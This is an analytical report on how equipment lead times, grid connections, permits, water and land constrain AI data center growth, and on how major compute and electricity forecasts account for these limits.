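# Equipment, Water, Land and Grid Connections as Limits on AI Compute Growth

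## What a data center needs before its chips can run

An AI data center is a group of buildings full of the specialized chips that train and run AI systems, and the equipment that powers and cools those chips. The chips sit in racks about the size of a refrigerator. According to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, the processors in one current rack draw over 100 kilowatts, while a whole rack in an ordinary data center commonly draws about 10. So much power in one rack requires liquid cooling, and thousands of these racks together need either a connection to the high-voltage grid or their own power plant.

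Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centers with a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice the peak demand of New York City. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) estimates that the power data centers require has roughly doubled every year. Continuing at that pace depends on chips and money, but also on transformers, turbines, cooling equipment, water, building permits and grid connections. These come from different manufacturers, utilities and local governments, each with its own waiting time.

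A data center needs equipment, water, land and a grid connection all at once, so a single missing item can leave expensive chips idle. Ambition Capital's *The Race for the Warm Shell* quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying he had chips he could not plug in because "I don't have warm shells to plug into". A warm shell is a building that already has power and cooling.

### Units of power and compute

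Power is the rate at which electricity flows, and energy is the total that flows over a period. Power is measured in watts. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. Energy is measured in kilowatt-hours (kWh), and a one-kilowatt heater uses one kWh in an hour. A 500 MW campus running at full capacity would use 500,000 kWh in an hour and about 4.4 billion kWh, or 4.4 terawatt-hours (TWh), in a year. Real sites use less because servers sit idle or go down for maintenance. Epoch AI puts average draw at 60–80% of capacity, which would be 2.6 to 3.5 TWh a year for this campus. Developers and utilities plan transformers and grid connections in megawatts because the equipment must still carry the full 500 MW at the peak.

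Less than half of that power reaches the AI chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* separates total facility power, which covers everything on the site, from IT power, which covers servers, networking and storage. Epoch assumes that total facility power is 1.2 times IT power at hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 times elsewhere, with most of the difference going to cooling. Inside the IT equipment, other processors, memory and networking also draw power, and Epoch usually divides by a further 1.74 to reach the chips alone. For a 500 MW campus with the 1.4 ratio:

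- IT power = 500 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 357 MW
- chip power = 357 ÷ 1.74 ≈ 205 MW

With the hyperscaler ratio, the chips get about 240 MW, so treating "500 MW" as chip power overestimates the number of chips more than twofold. To estimate the power needed for all the AI chips sold as of 2025, Epoch AI multiplied their rated power by 2.5.

Sites also use different chips, so analysts convert their computing capacity into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Epoch bases the conversion on peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI training:

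H100-equivalents = number of chips × operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

Epoch AI's database lists OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, with 824 MW of IT power and about 1.02 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 1,240 per megawatt of IT power. At that rate the 500 MW campus would hold about 440,000 H100-equivalents. Newer chips tend to do more work per watt, so the same campus would hold more compute if it opened later with newer chips.

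### From land purchase to running chips

Suppose a developer wants to build that 500 MW campus in the United States. It would be about two and a half times the average size of the sites in Epoch's database, but much smaller than the largest.

The developer starts with site control, a legal hold on the land through a purchase, a lease or a contract to buy. *Site selection considerations for hyperscale data centers*, by the law firm Reed Smith, suggests writing due-diligence periods and conditions into the land contract so that the buyer can check approvals and infrastructure before closing. LVI Associates (2025), a recruitment firm and not the strongest authority, allows two to six months to check power, fiber, flood risk and zoning.

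Zoning can take much longer. Rodgers Consulting's *General Data Center Development Approval Process* (2026) lists the stages for Maryland: 12–24 months for rezoning, 12–18 for a preliminary plan, 6–9 for a site plan, 2–3 for a grading permit and 1–2 for a building permit. Done one after another, these take 33–56 months, or 21–32 if the land already has the right zoning. Rezoning is faster in Lee County, Florida, where the county's *Planned Development Rezoning* gives nine months as typical for planned developments of any kind.

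In Maryland, the preliminary plan covers water and sewer service, so their review falls within those 12–18 months. The developer submits a forecast of water and sewer needs and a hydraulic analysis of the system. The state handles permits to appropriate water separately.

For power, the campus counts as a large load, a single customer big enough to need its own connection study. *New York Large Load Transmission Interconnections*, a timetable the utility National Grid published in March 2026, allows 1–3 months for early talks and 6–12 months for a system impact study, in which the state's grid operator examines how the new load would affect reliability. National Grid then takes 9–15 months to work out the necessary upgrades and their cost. Engineering, procurement and construction take at least two more years. The whole process takes at least 40 months even if every study finishes at the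 fast end of its range, and at least 54 months at the slow end. In some metropolitan areas the wait is seven to ten years, according to Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026) in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

A developer can avoid some of the wait for a grid connection by generating power on site. When xAI's Memphis data center opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid. The company installed 422 MW of gas turbines while it waited for an upgrade, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026). An on-site plant has to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in demand without help from the grid. The International Energy Agency estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that reliable on-site gas power requires 30–70% more generating equipment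 than the demand it serves. A 500 MW campus would therefore need 650–850 MW of generators. The agency doubts that on-site generation is necessarily faster at scale, because turbines are also scarce.

Either way, the campus needs a substation. Its power transformers lower the voltage of the incoming electricity, and its switchgear, a set of breakers and switches, controls and isolates the circuits. The lead time for transformers, from order to delivery, is two to three years, according to *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter summary of the International Energy Agency's 2026 findings.

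Building construction is the stage that satellites can see. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), which draws on Epoch's tracking, reports that data centers take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to operation. Builds seem to be getting faster. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) followed 138 US projects due online in 2025 and found a median build time five months shorter than its earlier baseline, with large campuses finishing about as quickly as small ones. SynMax sells this monitoring data. It also excluded extreme delays and the very fastest projects from its medians, so its figure describes an ordinary build and gives little indication of the risk of a long delay.

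Once the roof is on, crews install the electrical equipment, cooling, racks and network, then test everything. Epoch AI assumes that this takes 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, including testing, and uses a later date if cooling or power equipment is still missing. This stage ran late at a 50 MW building in New Jersey for the cloud company Nebius. The developer, DataOne, planned to deliver the building in four months from March 2025. The shell went up very quickly, but suppliers delivered some equipment late, and in mid-December crews were still installing half of the chillers, the machines that carry heat out of the building. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the building was complete in January or February 2026, after 10–11 months, which they still consider very fast for the industry.

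Published estimates of how long a data center project takes vary widely because they start at different points. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes the largest sites going from empty land to operation in under two years. Giga Energy's *Data center construction guide*, from an equipment vendor, allows 18–30 months from concept to commissioning, while Knuhtsen and colleagues write that the path from land purchase to delivery can take more than four years. Epoch starts counting at visible land clearing or local construction permits, when a developer may already have spent years on approvals and power. Its database also leaves out planned sites that have not started construction, so a project still waiting for permission to build does not appear in its build times. Epoch's short build times are therefore good evidence that construction is quick, but weak evidence about how long projects wait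 before it starts.

### The critical path

A competent developer works on several of these steps at once. The grid study can proceed while the county reviews the site plan and a factory builds the transformer. Some steps have to wait for others. For example, crews cannot pour foundations before the county issues a permit. The longest chain of dependent steps, called the critical path, sets the date on which the campus becomes energized capacity, meaning capacity that is built, connected and able to run chips.

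Suppose a developer applies for a permit, orders a transformer and requests a grid connection on the same day. The permit takes one year, the transformer 2.5 years and the grid connection four years. Construction takes two years after the permit is granted, and installing and testing the transformer takes six months.

| Chain of steps | Calculation | Finished after |
|---|---|---|
| Permit, then construction | 1 + 2 | 3 years |
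| Transformer, then installation and testing | 2.5 + 0.5 | 3 years |
| Grid connection | 4 | 4 years |

The campus opens after four years. If the factory delivers the transformer a year sooner, the opening date doesn't change, because the transformer just sits in storage for longer. If the utility instead cuts the connection time by 18 months, to 2.5 years, the campus opens only 12 months sooner, after three years, because it must then wait for the permit and the transformer.

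This reasoning applies to the transformer in the example, which the developer buys for the campus. The utility may need transformers too, and the wait for those is part of the four-year grid connection. In its timetable, National Grid starts buying equipment with long lead times only in the last stage, after 16–30 months of talks and studies. Getting the utility's transformers faster could therefore let the data center open sooner. *Speed to Power* (Kahrl and Frick, 2026), a report for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, lists 41 ways to speed up connections, two of which are relevant here. Utilities could buy equipment before they need it, or large customers could build some of the grid facilities themselves.

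In many places the grid connection probably takes the longest. The World Economic Forum (2026) puts it at four to ten years in many regions, compared with two to three years to plan and build an AI data center. Participants consulted for Idaho National Laboratory's *Bridging the Gap for Powering Data Centers* (2026) also said that construction outpaces grid upgrades, permitting and the purchase of large transformers. But the main source of delay differs from site to site. A Maryland project that needs rezoning could spend 33 months on approvals and another year on construction even if all went well, which is longer than the fastest grid connection in National Grid's timetable.

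### Lead time and throughput

A long lead time delays a project only if the developer orders too late. In the example above, a developer who orders the transformer on the day of the land purchase is not delayed by the 2.5-year wait. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that hyperscalers now secure transformers and switchgear while still defining a project. When lead times jump, developers who did not plan for the change are delayed once. The industry can then order further ahead and keep growing at its earlier rate, as long as factories ship enough equipment.

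Suppliers' throughput is the quantity they can deliver in a year. If all the factories together make 100 large transformers a year and have a backlog of 250 (firm orders accepted but not yet delivered), a new customer waits 250 ÷ 100 = 2.5 years. If orders then rise to 150 a year while output stays at 100, the backlog grows by 50 a year, so the wait is 3 years after one year and 3.5 years after two. If every customer reacts by ordering earlier, the backlog grows faster, but the factories still ship 100 transformers a year. Early ordering therefore determines which customers get those transformers, but it cannot supply a buildout that needs 150 a year.

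The length of a wait is therefore a poor guide by itself to how fast data centers can grow, and annual output is a better one. A lead time can hold steady at 2.5 years during rapid growth if factories expand as fast as their orders. If a lead time is short but getting longer, orders are outpacing output.

Buyers compete for future production through slot reservations, which are deposits paid before a firm order. For on-site power systems, Knuhtsen and colleagues have heard that prepayments of 10–15% are now standard, which shuts out customers with less capital. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, the 500 MW campus would cost about $15 billion, roughly two-thirds of it for servers and networking. Its owner can afford to pay far more than a small utility to avoid a delay. Even if equipment output stayed fixed, AI data centers could therefore keep growing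 for a while by taking a larger share of it from other buyers.

Manufacturers can also increase output, but Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that expanding production takes two to three years. A production limit that holds back data centers in 2027 may be gone by 2030 if manufacturers decide to invest now.

### Energy limits and non-energy limits

This report treats turbines and grid connections separately from energy because fuel can be plentiful while the means of turning it into power at a particular site are scarce. Works in Progress argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centers but has difficulty delivering it to them. The world total also looks manageable, since the IEA expects data centers to use 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of global electricity demand.

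Grid operators also treat power delivery and power supply separately. When they study a large load, they check whether lines and substations can carry the extra demand. RMI's *Understanding Large Load Interconnection* explains that this process does not assess whether there are enough power plants to serve the customer reliably. A shortage of fuel, or of generation across a region, is best treated as an energy limit, while waits for turbines, transformers and grid connections are non-energy limits.

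Limits on energy are hard to separate from limits on equipment and grid connections. Works in Progress reports that PJM, the largest US grid operator, failed in 2025 to buy enough future generating capacity to meet its projected demand. Part of the shortfall comes from equipment and queues, because new power plants must wait for grid connections and new gas plants need the same scarce turbines. The median wait for a connection rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023.

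Oracle's planned campus in New Mexico is just as hard to classify. Its developers gave up on gas turbines after permitting trouble and switched to fuel cells, which still need gas. The region may have enough gas for the campus, but the pipeline that would bring it to the site then failed to get the approvals it needed, and Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their estimate of first power to 2029.

A forecaster who models "power" as one input may already have allowed for slow grid connections. Subtracting those delays again would count them twice and make the forecast too pessimistic.

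## What the main compute forecasts count and leave out

Some compute forecasts estimate how much of each scarce input will be available and work out how much compute that allows. Others extend the past growth of compute and calculate how much power and money it would take. Banks and energy agencies forecast the electricity use of all data centers, including ordinary ones that run websites and company software. Hardly any of these forecasts has a separate variable for transformers, turbines, cooling equipment or water.

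That omission matters less if another part of the forecast already reflects delays in getting equipment and grid connections. For instance, a forecaster who takes a growth rate from a utility's plans also adopts the utility's assumptions about its own grid.

### Epoch AI's 2024 forecast

In August 2024, Epoch AI published *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, which examined whether the compute used to train the largest AI models could keep growing about fourfold a year until the end of the decade. Training compute is the total number of calculations in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the trend continued, the largest training run in 2030 would take about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 10,000 times as much.

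Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of four limits would allow in 2030, with 80% confidence intervals:

| Limit | Largest training run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip manufacturing | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

Latency, the delay while chips finish each step and pass on the results, sets a minimum time for training a model of a given size. Given all four limits, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible, so the trend could last until 2030. It expected power to run short first, then chips.

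To estimate how much power such a run would need, Epoch AI started from Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta trained on 16,000 H100 chips. At 1,700 watts per chip, including the supporting hardware and cooling, that cluster needed 27 MW. The 2030 run would use about 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and training runs to last three times as long. Together these changes cut the power needed by a factor of 24:

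27 MW × 5,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 5,600 MW, or about 6 GW

Epoch AI then estimated how much power the best-supplied US company could gather for one run, spread over several data centers.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All US data centers in 2030 | 40 GW, growing 15% a year | about 90 GW |
| Data centers not used for AI | 37 GW, growing 8% a year | about 60 GW |
| Left for AI | 90 − 60 | about 30 GW |
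| Share available for one run | 33% (largest company) × 80% (training) | about 26% |
| Power for the largest run | 30 GW × 26% | about 8 GW |

The central estimates left a small margin, with 8 GW available for a run that needed 6 GW. The estimate of available power ranged from 2 to 45 GW.

The third row subtracts the capacity used by ordinary data centers from the total to get AI's share, so the result is sensitive to small errors. If total capacity grew 20% a year instead of 15%, it would reach about 119 GW and leave 59 GW for AI, nearly twice as much as at 15%. At 10% a year, it would reach 71 GW and leave only 11 GW.

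Much therefore depends on the 15% growth rate, which Epoch AI took largely from utilities and analysts. Dominion, the largest utility in Northern Virginia, was planning for 10–15% a year, and a smaller Virginia utility, NOVEC, expected 17%. Goldman Sachs projected 15%, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) considered the same rate possible if AI use expanded quickly.

Epoch AI wrote that transmission lines typically take about 10 years to complete, that new power plants had recently waited an average of five years to connect to the grid, and that transformers could take up to two years to arrive. None of these times is a variable in its model, so someone who believes that transformers now take three years instead of two can't enter that change.

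Instead, Epoch AI treated the waits as a reason for caution. It calculated that AI developers could afford new power plants, but it was unsure how fast the grid could expand, so it capped the power supply at what utilities and independent analysts were forecasting. The cap accounts for grid limits indirectly. A utility that plans for 10–15% growth has presumably considered how many lines and substations it can build, so its plan already includes some waiting for transformers and permits. But the plan also reflects how many customers the utility expects, and the growth rate alone doesn't show whether construction or demand is limiting it.

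Epoch AI also assumed in its model a correlation of 0.5 between growth in US data center power and growth in chip production, reasoning that large investments in chips would come with large investments in power. This makes the model less likely to produce a future with plentiful chips and scarce power, which a long grid connection queue would cause.

The forecasts cover permits only for power plants, transmission lines and gas pipelines. They include the electricity used for cooling but do not estimate how much cooling equipment manufacturers can supply. Epoch AI noted that the United States added a net 250 GW of gas plants between 2000 and 2010 and put the construction time for a plant at under two years, but it did not consider the supply of turbines. *The IEA Weighs in* now gives a lead time of five years for the turbine alone. None of the forecasts mentions cooling water or permits for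 the data centers themselves, even in the notes and appendices.

### Forecasts that extend a trend

In August 2025, Epoch AI and EPRI estimated that the largest training runs of 2030 would need 4 to 16 GW. The 2024 estimate of 6 GW falls within that range, but the upper end is twice the 8 GW that Epoch AI had then expected the best-supplied company to have.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, assumes that recent growth will continue unless there is an obvious reason for it to stop. On that assumption, training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, and the largest models of 2030 use about 1,000 times as much as those of 2025. The total stock of AI chips grows more slowly, at 2.3-fold a year. Both rates can hold for a while because the largest training runs can take a growing share of the stock, of which one frontier run used only about 2.5%.

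In this method, power is mainly a result of the forecast. Epoch AI calculated that the power demands of frontier AI would grow about 2.1-fold a year, then considered whether that was feasible. It named a shortage of chips or energy as one of the most credible reasons for a slowdown, along with a change in investor sentiment or tight regulation. It also expected companies to spread large workloads over several data centers, which would reduce the power needed at each one.

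Forecasts that extrapolate past growth already include some physical delay, because past data centers also had to wait for transformers and permits. They do not account for any increase in those waits since then, so they will overestimate growth until developers order equipment earlier, and for longer if factories cannot raise output.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* focuses on lead time, but uses the term to mean how long a whole project to build a new AI model takes, including planning. Epoch AI argues that investors are unlikely to fund a thousandfold increase in compute all at once. They would rather pay for a tenfold increase, look at the returns and decide whether to continue. The longer each project takes, the longer they wait before funding the next one. By this reasoning, late equipment could slow growth even if every project eventually received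 everything it ordered.

### Forecasts based on chip supply

In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. The forecast is a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group.

Dean forecast growth of about 2.2-fold a year, with chips becoming 1.35 times as efficient each year and factories producing 1.65 times as much chip area. The chip-area rate came from the two manufacturing steps that Dean considered scarcest: advanced packaging, which connects processors to their memory, and the production of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Dean expected capacity in both to double every year, then divided that growth by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make.

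Dean estimated electricity demand only at the end, by multiplying the stock of chips by the power each would need. The result was about 60 GW for AI worldwide in December 2027, including 50 GW in the United States, or around 3.5% of the country's generating capacity. This suggests that AI would not use up the country's electricity, but it does not show whether utilities could connect so many sites in time. Dean's yearly figures rise from 29 GW in 2026 to 62 GW in 2027. If the US share stayed at five-sixths, more than 27 GW of new AI capacity would have to open there in a single year. Cooling is the only other physical input included, and it is counted as part of the cost of a data center.

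The AI Futures Project's 2025 estimates reached 435 GW of AI compute worldwide by 2030. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario about Europe's place in AI and draws on the group's forthcoming work, reports that the group now expects slower growth. This is mainly because a shortage of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips, limits chip production.

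Europe 2031 forecasts about 370 GW by 2031, up from roughly 30 GW at the start of 2026, with annual growth slowing from about 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold. As a check, it assumes that the world will have about 700 EUV machines by 2031. If half of their output went into AI chips, the machines could supply 390–430 GW between 2026 and 2031, slightly more than the forecast requires.

Sites and grid connections affect only how the forecasters divide this total among regions. For Europe, they added up existing and announced AI data centers of at least 10 MW and got almost 21 GW by 2031. This assumes that developers will complete most of the announced projects, though the forecasters acknowledge that some may never go ahead.

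They also argue that building more data centers in Europe probably wouldn't raise the world total, because the chip supply chain is already running close to its maximum. By the same logic, if a county rejects a data center, the chips just go somewhere else. This holds only if there are enough finished buildings ("warm shells") elsewhere to take them, and Nadella said that chips had arrived faster than warm shells at Microsoft.

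### Forecasts of electricity demand

The International Energy Agency gives physical limits more weight. Its 2026 report, *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, projects that data centers will use 950 TWh in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025. Its 2025 report projected almost the same amount for 2030, just over 945 TWh, according to PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030*. Yet the largest technology companies expected to raise their capital spending by another 75% in 2026.

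In *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA, Kauf (2026) explains that the outlook hardly moved because bottlenecks in energy and technology supply chains are holding back near-term growth. Kauf lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, new transmission lines, memory and advanced packaging. The IEA adds that the wave of applications is straining planning systems and that communities are opposing projects.

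Physical limits therefore influence the IEA's central projection. However, the agency's summary does not separate the effect of transformers from that of memory chips, so a reader can't tell how much the projection should rise if transformers became easier to get. PV Tech reported that the IEA also used near-term server shipments as a key input to its 2025 projection, which ties the energy forecast to chip supply. One of the IEA's alternative cases has persistent bottlenecks in the energy sector.

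The agency treats the bottlenecks mainly as a delay, with extra growth possible after 2030 once investment has eased the shortages of energy equipment and chips. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reported in November that the agency still expected demand to double by the end of the decade.

Gartner, a research and advisory firm, also expects trouble by 2030. Its analysts suggest that access to power, rather than chips, might limit AI (Amir, 2026, *Report claims power demands may halt AI data center advances soon*). "Access to power" covers both energy limits and waits for equipment or connections, so Gartner's warning is hard to compare with the other forecasts.

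The forecast in Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) starts from individual projects. The data provider Aterio tracks each site's location, permits and construction, using official announcements and satellite images. Goldman Sachs adds up the scheduled capacity, reduces the total to account for late and canceled projects, and assumes that data centers use 70% of their capacity. In the forecast, US data center power demand rises from 31 GW in 2025 to 66 GW in 2027.

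Although this method has no separate variable for transformer shortages, a shortage would show up as sites that open late. One advantage is that the forecaster doesn't need to know the cause of each delay. But developers' schedules cover only the next few years, and past rates of delay may be a poor guide if many more projects start competing for the same equipment.

The IEA and Goldman Sachs figures are hard to reconcile. Goldman's forecast of 66 GW of US demand in 2027, sustained throughout the year, comes to about 580 TWh, more than 60% of what the IEA expects worldwide in 2030. If both forecasters count the same kinds of data center, and the rest of the world uses no more in 2027 than it did in 2025, world demand would be about 790 TWh in 2027. That would leave only 160 TWh for growth over the next three years. Either the US buildout will fall well short of Goldman's forecast, growth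 will slow sharply after 2027, or the IEA's projection is too low.

### How the forecasts treat six inputs

The table compares the forecasts that rely on supply estimates or project data. An input is "modelled" if it has its own variable or data in the forecast, and "mentioned" if the forecaster only discusses it. The entries for the IEA and Goldman Sachs describe their published summaries.

| Forecast | Transformers | Turbines | Grid queue | Cooling | Water | Permits |
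|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (2024) | Mentioned | Absent | Mentioned | Mentioned, as electricity use | Absent | Mentioned, for energy projects |
| Dean | Absent | Absent | Absent | Mentioned, as a cost | Absent | Absent |
| Europe 2031 | Absent | Absent | Mentioned | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| IEA (2026) | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned, as heat per rack | Absent | Mentioned |
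| Goldman Sachs | Absent | Absent | Mentioned, as duplicate applications | Absent | Absent | Modelled, in project data |

The only modelled entry is for permits, in the project data that Goldman Sachs uses. No row includes water. Forecasters may have judged that developers can easily work around a lack of water, or they may not have looked into it.

### Checking the 2024 forecast

The central figure in Epoch AI's 2024 forecast was 90 GW of US data center capacity in 2030. Goldman Sachs expects about 95 GW by the end of 2027. At the 15% annual growth Epoch AI assumed, capacity would be only about 61 GW by then.

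The comparison depends on how each forecaster defines capacity. Epoch AI counted the rated power of whole sites, including cooling, and checked its starting figure of 40 GW in two ways. First, it divided average consumption of about 20 GW by the 40–60% of capacity that data centers typically used, which gave 33–50 GW. Second, it multiplied SemiAnalysis's count of IT capacity in North America by 1.5 for ordinary data centers and 1.2 for AI data centers, which gave 36 GW at the end of 2023 and 48 GW at the end of 2024.

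Goldman Sachs does not specify whether its 95 GW covers whole sites or only IT equipment. If it covers whole sites, it is slightly above Epoch AI's figure for 2030. If it covers only IT equipment, the same multipliers give a whole-site total of 114–143 GW, which is much further above Epoch AI's figure. The 2024 forecast looks too low under either definition.

The two forecasts nearly agree about 2025. Goldman Sachs expects 13.6 GW to be added in 2026 and 36.3 GW in 2027, which implies about 45 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's growth rate gives 46 GW. If both count whole sites, the 2024 forecast was almost exactly right for its first year, and the whole gap between the two forecasts comes from construction that Goldman Sachs expects in 2026 and 2027.

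Most of that construction had not yet happened when Goldman Sachs published its forecast in May 2026. Developers added 8.5 GW in 2025 and 2.2 GW in the first quarter of 2026, almost the same annual pace. Capacity would need to grow by 9 GW a year from the end of 2025 to reach 90 GW by the end of 2030, so Epoch AI's figure would be about right if developers kept building at their current pace. Even if half of the additions expected in 2027 never arrived, capacity would be about 77 GW at the end of that year and would need to grow by only 13 GW over the next three years to reach 90 GW.

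OpenAI's plans also suggest that the forecast was too low. In 2024, Epoch AI assumed that the largest company would have about 10 GW in 2030, a third of the 30 GW available for AI. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI internally forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 GW in 2025. These plans are weaker evidence than the national figures because they come from one company and may include capacity outside the United States. They are also a poor guide to the size of the largest training run, since OpenAI needs much of its capacity to serve users.

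Dean's power estimates also look low so far. Dean put AI's worldwide power requirement at 15 GW for 2025, while Europe 2031 estimates that AI data centers had about 30 GW of capacity at the start of 2026. This doesn't necessarily mean there were twice as many chips as Dean forecast. Dean assumed 750 watts per H100-equivalent, so less efficient hardware or half-filled buildings would add gigawatts without adding as much compute.

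Epoch AI's forecast came out low because it used forecasts of probable growth to estimate the fastest growth possible, a choice Epoch AI acknowledged was arguably conservative. Utilities were already struggling to predict demand. In 2022, as Epoch AI noted, Georgia Power said it would need 17 times more electricity than it had forecast 18 months earlier. The Goldman Sachs projection that Epoch AI cited in 2024 implied average US demand of about 46 GW in 2030, but the bank now expects 66 GW in 2027.

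A forecast can therefore leave out limits on turbines, water and site permits and still be too low. Adding those limits to Epoch AI's model would have lowered its figure and probably made it less accurate. But the limits may still be slowing construction. Developers might have built more with faster grid connections, and comparing a forecast with the outcome cannot show how much more.

Subtracting delays from Epoch AI's 90 GW or the IEA's 950 TWh risks counting them twice, because both figures already allow for some waiting. Dean's forecast includes no such allowance, so its total could reasonably be reduced for a shortage of substations in 2027 if the chips could not go to another site that was ready.

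## The case that physical limits will hold compute below forecast

Physical limits could slow data center growth later in the decade, even though some past forecasts of that growth were too low. People who expect this slowdown think developers will soon have the money and chips for more data centers than manufacturers, utilities and local governments can get ready. Compute would then grow more slowly than chip production or past trends suggest.

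### Who expects a slowdown

The IEA holds a moderate version of this view. It contrasts the pace of AI with "the speed of the physical, social and economic systems that underpin it". The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that physical bottlenecks are already "limiting the rate at which data centres can expand". But the agency doesn't expect growth to stop. Its satellite tracking shows that the most advanced AI data centers more than tripled in capacity in 18 months.

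Gartner's warnings are stronger. Gartner (2024) predicted that a lack of power would constrain 40% of existing AI data centers by 2027, and that shortages would limit the growth of new ones from 2026. In June 2026, Gartner (2026) said that "AI capacity is now constrained by power availability" and that grid supply would be insufficient for future data centers. Yet Gartner (2025) expected data centers to use 980 TWh in 2030, and seven months later the firm raised that forecast to over 1,200 TWh, at least a quarter more than the IEA projects. Gartner evidently expects demand to exceed grid supply even while the grid delivers far more power than it does now.

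The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, predicted for 2026 that "Developers will not outrun the power shortage". It expects the long timelines of large power projects to be a constraint, although it also cites a projection that global data center demand will grow by 75–125 GW through 2030. The institute sells services to companies that worry about power, so its prediction should be treated with some caution. Technology executives have made similar statements. Works in Progress quotes Mark Zuckerberg as saying that Meta would build bigger AI clusters "if we could get the energy to do it".

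Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes a more detailed case in its policy paper *Build AI in America* (2025). It estimated that AI in the United States would need at least 50 GW of power by 2028. It expected a single training run to use a 2 GW data center in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028, so a handful of competing companies would need 20–25 GW for their largest runs alone. Since construction could take up to two years, developers would have to get permits by 2026. Many permits take at least that long to get, and Anthropic concluded that the country was "not on track".

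However, Anthropic thought the buildout was possible. It asked the federal government to speed up permits, offer federal land, help build transmission lines and, if national security required it, order utilities to connect certain projects. The company had an interest in getting this help. Its prediction also depended on policy and applied only to the United States. A shortage of American sites could send chips abroad without lowering the world total.

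The better argument for physical limits concerns what each site needs and how quickly suppliers and officials can provide it. A popular but weaker argument compares growth rates. *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026) reports a finding by the insurance broker Howden that demand from data centers is growing 19% a year and the grid only 2%. But data centers use a small part of the grid's power. If they use 5%, then 19% growth in their demand adds only about 1% to the total.

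### Every site needs every input

A data center needs all its inputs, so the scarcest one limits how much capacity developers can add. Suppose manufacturers could supply transformers for 30 GW of new sites a year and cooling for 25 GW, but utilities and on-site plants could power only 15 GW. Developers would open 15 GW a year, and extra transformers would not raise that figure.

A site that needs more inputs is also more likely to be late. If a site needs six inputs, each has a 90% chance of arriving on time, and the delays are unrelated, the chance that all six arrive on time is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. Anthropic applied the same reasoning to approvals. A site may need land-use and environmental permits from federal, state and local authorities, and approvals for transmission lines and a grid connection.

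This step is the reason a single lead time or throughput limit is enough to delay a site that has everything else, and is not itself a limit of either kind.

The best reply to this argument is that many inputs have substitutes. A developer can generate power on site or choose a cooling system that uses less water, and Anthropic acknowledged that a data center can start at partial capacity before all its power is connected. A shortage of one input therefore lowers total compute only if its substitutes are scarce too.

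### AI competes with other buyers

Data centers buy the same transformers, switchgear and turbines as factories, utilities replacing old equipment, and companies switching from fuel to electricity. Some of those factories are part of the AI supply chain. The first phase of a chip plant that TSMC is building in Arizona will draw 200 MW, according to Works in Progress.

The competition is clearest for gas turbines. In S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026), Mitsubishi Power's regional head, Javier Cavada, puts annual demand above 100 GW, three times its pre-pandemic level. He attributes this to AI, worries about energy security, and the need for plants that can balance wind and solar power. This is a throughput problem because all these buyers must share the factories' annual output.

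AI developers can respond to shortages by outbidding other buyers, but this works only until they dominate the market. A Siemens Energy spokesman told Utility Dive that data centers accounted for 65% of the gas turbine orders the company's gas division had secured so far that fiscal year. If AI had the same share of the whole market, outbidding every other buyer would increase its supply by only about 54%. Where its share is still small, outbidding could support several years of growth.

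### Manufacturers fear idle factories

A manufacturer can have good reason to expand slowly even while customers are queuing. With a full order book, it can charge high prices for everything it makes. If it builds another factory and the boom ends, it has to pay for an idle plant while prices fall on all its products. Turbine makers have already been through one such bust. *The IEA Weighs in* reports that manufacturers plan modest increases at existing factories and few new factories.

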